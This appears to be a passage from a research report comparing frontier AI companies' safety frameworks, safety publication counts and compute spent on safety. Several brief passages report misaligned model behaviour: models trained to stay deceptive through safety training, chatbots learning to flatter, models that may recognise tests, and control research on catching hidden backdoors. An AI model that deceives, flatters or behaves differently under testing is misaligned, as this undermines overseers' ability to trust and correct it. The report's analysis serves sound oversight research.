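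By this report's definition, that makes cyberattacks a peripheral risk at Anthropic, even though its chief executive names them alongside biological weapons as the main examples of misuse in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic says it limits the policy to its most central measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and uses other documents where the law requires more.

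Two companies can also list the same risk but judge it against different baselines. Suppose a new model can help a science graduate make a known biological weapon, and two rival models can already do the same. OpenAI compares new models with the tools people had in 2021, so it would probably rate this one High. Meta considers whether a model makes possible something that existing tools, including other companies' models, do not, so the same model might not reach Meta's highest threshold.

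### Why slow harms stay outside

The Frontier Model Forum gives four reasons for putting a risk in a framework:

- The model adds to the danger, and is not just a substitute for something equally useful, such as a search engine.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, affecting many people or costing tens of billions of dollars.
- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible, so the company may have no time to react.

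These are sensible reasons to treat a biological weapon differently from a rude answer, but they apply less well to harms that are frequent, spread across many people or slow to appear.

Wrong medical advice, such as recommending an adult dose for a toddler, is a frequent harm. If a chatbot with a billion users contributed to the death of one user in 500,000, it would contribute to 2,000 deaths. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites as a model, classes an event as catastrophic from 1,000 deaths. The better argument for leaving medical advice out of the risks that can stop a release is that people could already find bad advice online, and that a company can correct its model after complaints.

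The harm from discrimination is more spread out. A hiring tool that marks women down slightly may never cause a single event that anyone would call a disaster, even if thousands of women miss out on jobs because of it. The Forum notes that governments everywhere recognise the dangers that frameworks cover, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. That difference matters for international agreement, but it has little bearing on how much harm a model does.

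Emotional dependence meets several of the Forum's conditions but develops too slowly to meet the one on speed. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can act as a devoted friend, so it adds a new risk. The number of users makes large-scale harm possible, and the path to it is easy to describe. But frameworks mostly apply before release, and testers cannot easily observe in a few weeks what happens to people over a year. That leaves OpenAI's method of correcting a model after release, which can help only if the company is looking for dependence.

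The Forum also applies its conditions unevenly. It accepts that dangers from autonomous AI are entirely novel and that there are no established methods for assessing them, but still lists them among the subjects on which companies are reaching consensus. Cohere excluded them because of the same lack of evidence. It would be hard to argue that the evidence for a rogue AI system is stronger than the evidence that some people become too attached to chatbots. The severity of the possible outcome is the reason to include the rogue system.

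OpenAI's conditions are stricter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability excludes harms that nobody has learned to measure, so the framework gives nobody a reason to learn how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Meta published their criteria but did not explain why the excluded risks failed to meet them.

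### A weapon and a friendship under Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. This would cover a model that can guide someone with a biology degree through making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. A separate threshold covers new kinds of weapon. A model reaches this second threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

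Anthropic tests for such abilities in several ways. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, it ran trials of how much the model helped novices and measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold.

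For a model that passes, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving these protections. Separate programs screen requests and answers for weapons material, and only vetted users receive exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the filters and has added controls against theft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Anthropic expects the protections to keep working but does not guarantee it, since attackers adapt. Even so, releasing the model to the public without filters would break the policy. Biological risk is central because it can restrict a model.

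If the testers found that lonely people who talked to the same model every evening for a month began to see their friends less, no threshold in Version 3.4 would apply. Version 3.4 covers catastrophic risks, which Anthropic describes as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It leaves other concerns to Anthropic's usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. A usage policy would not help much, because these people are not misusing the model.

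Anthropic's staff might well retrain the model, and its managers could delay the release, since the company reserves the right to pause whenever it chooses. But the policy doesn't require either step, so a manager could agree that the finding was troubling and still release the model without breaking any rule. Google DeepMind's category for manipulation might catch some cases, but people can come to depend on a chatbot that never tries to change their minds.

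### Persuasion leaves one framework and manipulation enters another

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included persuasion as a category with its own thresholds, but the April 2025 version removed it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Persuasion fits the five conditions poorly because its effects are hard to measure and usually build up over time.

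One critic, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The critic had considered the persuasion category one of the framework's strengths, and objected that OpenAI had not even kept it as a subject for research. When the critic put OpenAI's argument to o3, one of the company's own models, o3 called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back, at least for research. This is not strong evidence, since chatbots tend to agree with the people who question them.

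Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only company to cover all four of the risk areas they looked for. Two companies with similar products had reached opposite conclusions within five months, which shows that the published criteria leave a lot of room for judgement.

OpenAI has since begun covering manipulation again, this time in its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU's code of practice names. OpenAI accepted this wider list when regulators asked for one, but had apparently not changed its mind about which risks it would track voluntarily.

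### When a rival's model weakens the safeguards

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it, so any estimate depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's threshold for help with biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's earlier policy used a 2023 baseline. A fixed date keeps the standard steady. If a company instead compares its model with those its rivals have released, the standard loosens whenever a less careful rival releases a more dangerous model.

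Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies referred explicitly or implicitly to comparisons with rival developers. OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first establish that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

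Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September, but it can still relax security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker protection. At Meta, a model reaches the highest threshold only if the disaster being assessed would not happen without that particular model. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with existing tools, which may include competitors' tools.

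The argument for such clauses is that a company's filters inconvenience its customers without protecting anyone if an attacker can get the same help from a different model that has no safeguards. Strict safeguards also cost money, though no company gives this as a reason in its framework.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can tell when these conditions apply. A company would have to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, and companies struggle to assess even their own models. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Some harms grow with the number of users, so if a small company's chatbot gives bad advice to people in a mental health crisis, a large company that copies its standards will hurt many more people. Williams and colleagues add that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator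 to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The objection about user numbers has limited force because the frameworks mostly leave out mental health. User numbers matter for cybercrime, but a determined terrorist needs only one unguarded model. The stronger objection is that risk can rise gradually, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If each of ten releases adds 5% to the existing risk, the total rises by 63%, even though no company's release looks reckless compared with the previous one. The Forum recognises this problem but has not solved it. It also points out that a fixed standard could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others ignore it.

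### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause alone

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's first policy in 2023 committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception that let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures.

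Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. For example, once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even users backed by a major state, or its own most privileged employees, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

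Anthropic's main reason is that safety depends on every developer. If one careful company stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of required controls too rigid for future models whose abilities it could not predict.

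In place of the old promise, Anthropic undertakes to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
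- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

These promises apply when Anthropic is so far ahead that a delay would harm it least, or when all its rivals are already behaving well. Neither applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the case people worry about most. Anthropic would reply that a promise it could not keep in such a race was worth little anyway. There is some merit in a company admitting this in advance.

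Critics of competitor clauses, such as Williams and colleagues, respond to the argument that careful companies fall behind by pointing out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and talented staff. Amodei similarly writes that recruits choose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies then copy those practices to compete for staff. If that is right, a promise to pause might have spread too. Both arguments can be true, though, because a rival can copy a testing programme fairly cheaply but could lose the market if it paused for six months.

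Anthropic also promised more openness, and must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the report relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. No simple test exists for misalignment, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on a series of claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also lists ways Anthropic could be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Outside readers can challenge far more in this argument than they could in a pass mark. But the argument cannot stop a release by itself, and the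 people who decide whether to accept it work for Anthropic.

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if, among other conditions, AI capabilities improve twice as fast as before, making two years' progress in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. It adjusted this definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where progress is steady but would have been much slower without AI.

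METR, an outside reviewer, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

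Under the 2023 policy, a result like this might have forced a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Under version 3.4, its main consequences are work on security and monitoring, outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, and the two conditional promises to delay. Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company acted alone, nine months after it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. Amodei presented its latest steps as voluntary and still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

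### What SaferAI's scores measure

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to do. They used 65 criteria based on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one the company had met in exemplary detail. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

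No company did well. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. That figure is the most useful because it compares companies with what their competitors have already written down, rather than with the standards of an industry such as nuclear power.

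Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Almost no company had a process for finding kinds of risk not already on its list, so someone would have to notice a new danger some other way before it could stop a release. Most companies kept discretion over important steps such as pausing, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Only Anthropic described anything like a dedicated executive for risk.

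These scores depend heavily on what the scorer values. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because it looked only at the frameworks, and Meta had written more explicit commitments. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to be meaningful. Four researchers scored or reviewed the frameworks, and they published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

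The scores also don't measure whether a company keeps its commitments or has set its thresholds in the right place. A company could earn marks for a clear threshold that is set too high for any dangerous model to reach. xAI earned marks for promising to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, which still included the promise to pause.

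## What company safety researchers publish

Frameworks cover only the dangers that could stop a release, but a company's scientists also work on problems that no framework mentions. Several groups have counted these scientists' papers by topic to find out what those problems are. A paper takes months of someone's time, so it is better evidence of priorities than an essay.

### Crowded and empty fields

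*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers came from the companies' websites and from a search for preprints with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. A paper counted if it could help developers build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. This excludes research on fixing models already in use, preventing the theft of model weights and protecting society from AI-enabled attacks.

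The corrected version of the study covers 80 papers, including some that a coding error had excluded from the original. Delaney and colleagues put each paper in the single category that fitted it best. They also asked what commercial reasons a company would have to pursue each kind of research. The last column of the table summarises their answers, and the labels "strong" and "weak" are simplifications.

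| Approach | What researchers do | Papers | Commercial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 31 | Strong: chatbots become more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | Translate a model's internal computations into concepts people understand | 19 | Indirect: helps with hiring, rules on explainable decisions and the design of later models |
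| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual inputs and under attack | 10 | Strong: opens up high-stakes uses such as surgery and driving |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | Strong: satisfies regulators and lets companies shape the tests |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to gather resources and influence | 3 | Weak: limits could make AI agents less useful |
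| Honest AI | Get models to report accurately what they have learned | 3 | Strong: customers need reliable answers |
| Safety by design | Look for safer alternatives to current training methods | 2 | Weak: any benefit is distant |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Moderate: also helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms | Build simple models that misbehave on purpose, in order to study them | 1 | Weak: may alarm the public and invite regulation |
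| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Mixed: agents need to cooperate, but blame is hard to assign |
| Control | Keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned | 0 | Weak: mainly lets companies use models they do not trust |

Human feedback and interpretability make up 50 of the 80 papers. None of the papers are on interactions between AI systems or on control, but this does not mean companies had ignored either subject. Google DeepMind has a team working on game theory and interactions between AI systems, but its papers were not counted because their titles lacked the right words or their first authors worked elsewhere. Control was a new subject, and Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly about it. That paper proposed, among other things, having a weaker but trusted model check a stronger model's code for hidden backdoors.

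### Which research pays

Companies have three commercial incentives to work on safety: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation and a more useful product. Training a chatbot on human feedback serves all three, because it makes the chatbot less likely to insult customers or give advice to criminals, and much more pleasant to use.

Model organisms offer almost none of these benefits. The name comes from biology, where researchers study mice when they cannot experiment on people. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may frighten the public and give regulators a reason to act. It may also be easier to sue for negligence, because the research would be evidence that it knew how its products could fail.

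The incentive theory explains these two extremes better than the areas in between. Honest AI has only three papers despite a very good commercial case, while interpretability has 19 papers with only an indirect commercial case. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may keep honesty research private because it improves their products, and that the interpretability papers, most of them from Anthropic, may reflect that company's values and history. Both explanations are plausible, but once secrecy and idealism can account for the exceptions, the theory can fit almost any result.

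Delaney and colleagues also predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would remain little studied unless governments, universities or philanthropists paid for the research. They expected that companies would probably do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They made an exception for Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered research on model organisms and might continue it against their commercial interests. Anthropic has since published more of this work on its alignment blog.

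### Before and after release

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) defined safety and reliability research much more widely, as any technical or policy work that identifies or reduces harm from AI or makes models more dependable, before or after release. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow these to 1,178 safety and reliability papers, which they sorted into eight categories with a language model. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half a paper.

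Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, both of which mostly happen before release. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. The alignment category is broad, because it includes making models "functional, helpful, and harmless", and product teams also want models to be functional and helpful.

Strauss and colleagues looked for research on deployed systems by searching titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks and settings. The table gives their counts and rates that adjust for the universities' larger output.

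| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addictive design | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
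| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers deal with these high-risk areas. Those are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so they understate how much safety research covers deployed systems. Strauss and colleagues also report how many papers on each topic were about safety. If that proportion is the same for companies and universities, these topics account for roughly 12% of companies' safety papers and 19% of universities'.

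The gap also varies a lot by topic. Companies write about medicine and misinformation at less than half the universities' rate, so a chatbot that recommends an adult's dose for a toddler falls into one of the areas they study least. Inaccuracy, which paying customers notice, is the one deployment problem to which companies clearly give a larger share of their output than universities do, at twice the rate. Even so, they published only 24 papers on it in five years, and Strauss and colleagues list invented facts among the neglected subjects.

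None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. Only four papers in the whole database examined moderation and filtering, which companies rely on every day to keep their products safe.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that leads researchers to focus on dangers in the model itself and largely overlook how people use it. The commercial explanation fits the table better, since worry about extinction would not lead anyone to study coding errors. Access to data matters too. Companies hold the records of users' conversations with their models, but publishing evidence of harm from those records could help people sue them. University researchers would gladly publish such evidence but cannot get the records.

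### Newer counts

A small study, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), compared three companies by using a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title alone. The share devoted to safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023.

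The data don't fully support that conclusion. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on its separate alignment blog, which the count apparently missed. Google DeepMind's list includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share even if its chatbot researchers work mostly on safety. The author accepts that the number of posts may have little to do with a company's real priorities.

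*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the three main machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026 (one of the 2026 conferences had not yet taken place). The model classed 2,328 as safety papers, using a definition centred on advanced AI and misalignment. Safety papers grew from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

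Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of these papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Together that is at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the total, and Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107. Most of the growth has come from researchers with no visible link to the established safety organisations and funders. Companies have more influence than their share of papers implies, however, because other researchers cite their work so often. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, the average company paper on generative AI had 78 citations and the average university paper had 22.

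In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences, three of them on ethics and society. They deliberately defined safety as company frameworks do, in terms of misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and counted discrimination and privacy as ethics. Using that definition, they found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers over the whole period, but safety overtook ethics in 2025.

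Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming made up 72% of the safety papers. Control, deception by models, tests for dangerous abilities and biological risk together made up 1.3% (28 papers), and only one paper was mainly about biological risk. Yet every framework compared in the previous section treats biological weapons as a risk that can restrict a release. The most likely explanation is that companies report these tests in system cards and keep the details private, because a paper on how a model helps someone make a pathogen could itself help someone make one. Conference papers are therefore a poor guide to how much work companies do on their central risks.

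Silva and Oduro found that about 94% of safety papers relied on automated scores, while 1.1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems. Among ethics papers, 10.5% studied people and 4.8% used evidence from deployed systems. These figures support the complaint about deployed systems, although Silva and Oduro did not separate companies from universities.

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly a result of the definition of safety, but some of the papers classified as ethics are about safety measures. Several found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. A company could count such a filter as safety work and treat the harm it causes as outside the scope of safety.

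### One paper under three definitions

In 2024, Jamie Hayes of Google DeepMind and colleagues published a paper on removing particular data from a trained model. They warned that people will get a false sense of privacy unless researchers test approximate methods of removal more carefully. Delaney and colleagues considered the paper valuable but left it out because it has little to do with large-scale risks. It would be a safety paper under Strauss and colleagues' definition, which includes a category for privacy and security, while Silva and Oduro would probably count it as ethics.

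Papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, also fall into different categories in the two studies. Delaney and colleagues would classify a method for stopping a model from giving out weapons instructions under such an attack as robustness research, while Strauss and colleagues would put it under privacy and security, alongside data leaks and stolen model weights. Someone who read the two studies in order might think that companies had moved from robustness to privacy, when they had only published more of the same kind of research.

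Estimates of how much AI research is about safety can double depending on the definition used. For 2025, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* put safety at 6.1% of accepted papers, and Silva and Oduro put it at 6.4%. Chalkidis and Søgaard found about 12% for a similar group of conferences, because their keywords also covered topics such as fairness and factual accuracy.

### Deskilling and addiction

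Chalkidis and Søgaard used this broad search to look for deskilling and addiction, two harms they thought researchers had overlooked. Deskilling is the gradual loss of an ability a person has stopped practising. Addiction is compulsive use that continues despite serious harm, and doctors do not yet recognise AI addiction as a formal diagnosis.

Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten papers on threats to people's thinking or mental health among about 18,000 at leading conferences in 2025. From 2022 to 2025, the full period they searched, they found only two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. Company documents had the same gap. A narrow idea of safety probably doesn't explain the gap, because the definition is so broad.

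The choice of conferences explains some of it. Research on how people use software often appears at conferences on human-computer interaction, which Chalkidis and Søgaard did not search. Their own review of the evidence also includes studies in which AI companies took part:

- Researchers including several from Microsoft surveyed more than 300 office workers and found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking.
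- The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks. Heavier users were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot.
- Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, an Anthropic researcher, tested 52 programmers. Those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at debugging, without being significantly faster.

The first two studies cannot establish causation, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more, but they show that companies have looked into these harms. The missing next step is for safety teams to regularly test new models for such effects and look for ways to prevent them. Meta lists skill atrophy as an emerging concern in its updated safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but it made no binding commitment to assess or reduce it.

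Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect, though they say these are largely their own perception. Laws already cover hate speech and illegal content, so companies have to deal with those. Customers want a product that feels comfortable and trustworthy. Dependence builds up over months of conversation, which makes it harder to see than an insult in a single answer. Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and universities tend to follow the industry's lead.

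The commercial reason seems the most important, because the obvious remedy for overuse is for people to use chatbots less. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose chatbots that ask users to think through part of a task themselves, and time limits for people who rely on them too heavily. The limits would be easy to build. Companies already cut off users of free plans when they reach a quota, and Anthropic has let some models end abusive conversations to protect the models' own welfare. A company that set limits to protect users would lose some of its most devoted customers, although lawsuits over chatbot dependence may make companies more willing to accept that loss.

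### What the counts leave out

Unpublished research is the biggest gap in what papers show about a company's safety work. A company may keep a defence against jailbreaks secret so that attackers cannot study it, so it may do more robustness work than its papers show. It may also withhold a method that would help competitors. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the companies and universities in their sample published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

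Secrecy distorts the share of a company's papers that are about safety even more than it distorts the totals. Companies publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, and each group completes one project per ten people. If the company publishes every safety project and one in nine of the others, half its papers will be about safety, although only a tenth of its researchers work on it. A high share may therefore show only that a company is more willing to publish safety research than other research. The compute, money and staff that go to safety are a better measure, but companies disclose much less about them.

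Counting papers also gives a year-long project by dozens of people the same weight as a short note by two. Dividing credit among authors shows which institutions did the work but not how much work it was. Citations are a rough measure of influence, but a single gap in the data can badly distort the totals. Strauss and colleagues' data lacked the citations for OpenAI's best-known paper on human feedback. There were about 13,000, enough to raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

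Publication counts don't measure the quality of research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies. In July 2026, the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for "existential safety" and Google DeepMind a D, although these three companies publish much of the best-known research. The grade covers research as well as company strategy, internal monitoring and support for outside researchers. The reviewers also questioned the field's reliance on interpretability and on monitoring models' written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention".

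Safety research is also useful publicity, which complicates using publications to judge a company's priorities. Interpretability research impresses the technical staff companies want to hire, and safety tests help companies argue that their products are safe. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) analysed OpenAI's web articles and research publications from 2015 to 2025. Safety and risk dominated both, and ethics was rare. The research publications kept subjects such as regulation, harmful content and engineering fairly distinct, but the web articles blended them into one broad idea of AI safety, so someone who read only the website would have trouble telling which of these problems OpenAI's researchers were working on.

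### Whether safety research should also sell

Human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots far more useful. There is a good argument for valuing this kind of safety work, though sceptics may discount it all as product development. A company will readily fund a safety method that improves its product, keep using it when money is short and apply it to every model it sells. Rivals will copy it even if no law requires them to. A method that makes a model slower and less helpful may never be used in a product, even if it is brilliant. On this view, safety researchers can do the most good by finding more techniques that companies would want anyway.

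The reply is that the market rewards safety only where customers can see it. Customers are less likely to complain about a chatbot that agrees with them than about a rude one, and they cannot complain about a deception they have not noticed. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that flatters them to a correct one, and that the models companies train to predict people's preferences sometimes rate the flattering answer higher too. Training on those preferences can therefore teach a chatbot to flatter. Safety research that makes models more useful may also speed up the arrival of the more dangerous systems it was meant to make safe.

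When safety research overlaps with a company's product, the company will probably use the resulting method, but the overlap is weak evidence of how much the company cares about safety. Research that a company has a commercial reason to avoid is better evidence. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to be deceptive and found that they generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. The paper may have helped Anthropic recruit, but it also gave customers and regulators a reason to doubt the safety methods that Anthropic and its rivals were using.

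## How much compute, money and staff goes to safety

Computing power, or compute, is expensive and scarce, so a frontier developer that gives more of it to safety researchers has less for training new models and serving customers. Companies publish few figures on how they divide their compute, and those figures are hard to compare.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date", as quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024).

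The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it was smaller than it sounds. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year and the team kept receiving 20% of the July 2023 amount, its share of the total would fall to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI also did not specify when the team would receive the compute. A person familiar with the team said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the last year (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

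The team got much less compute than promised under any of these readings. About six people told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from the regular budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage limited its work on more ambitious ideas.

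OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. It moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's wider research.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to the allegations. The sources also disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when one of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for more. That influence mattered a great deal because the promise of compute had no agreed formula.

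After the team closed, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to focus more on testing models in development and less on theoretical work on future ones. That change in priorities could justify giving the promised compute to other safety teams, but Kahn's report contains no sign that OpenAI did so.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development (R&D) compute from 13 to 20 July, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. AI-driven research used about 12%. The two figures may overlap, since AI agents can do safety research too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies allocate compute, how much AI research AI does itself, and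 how well people oversee AI agents.

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor figures like the 6%, but for now that figure is the company's own estimate for a single week, which may not be typical. If safety researchers use 6 of 100 units of compute and a new training run adds 50 units to the total, their share falls to 4% even though they still use 6 units.

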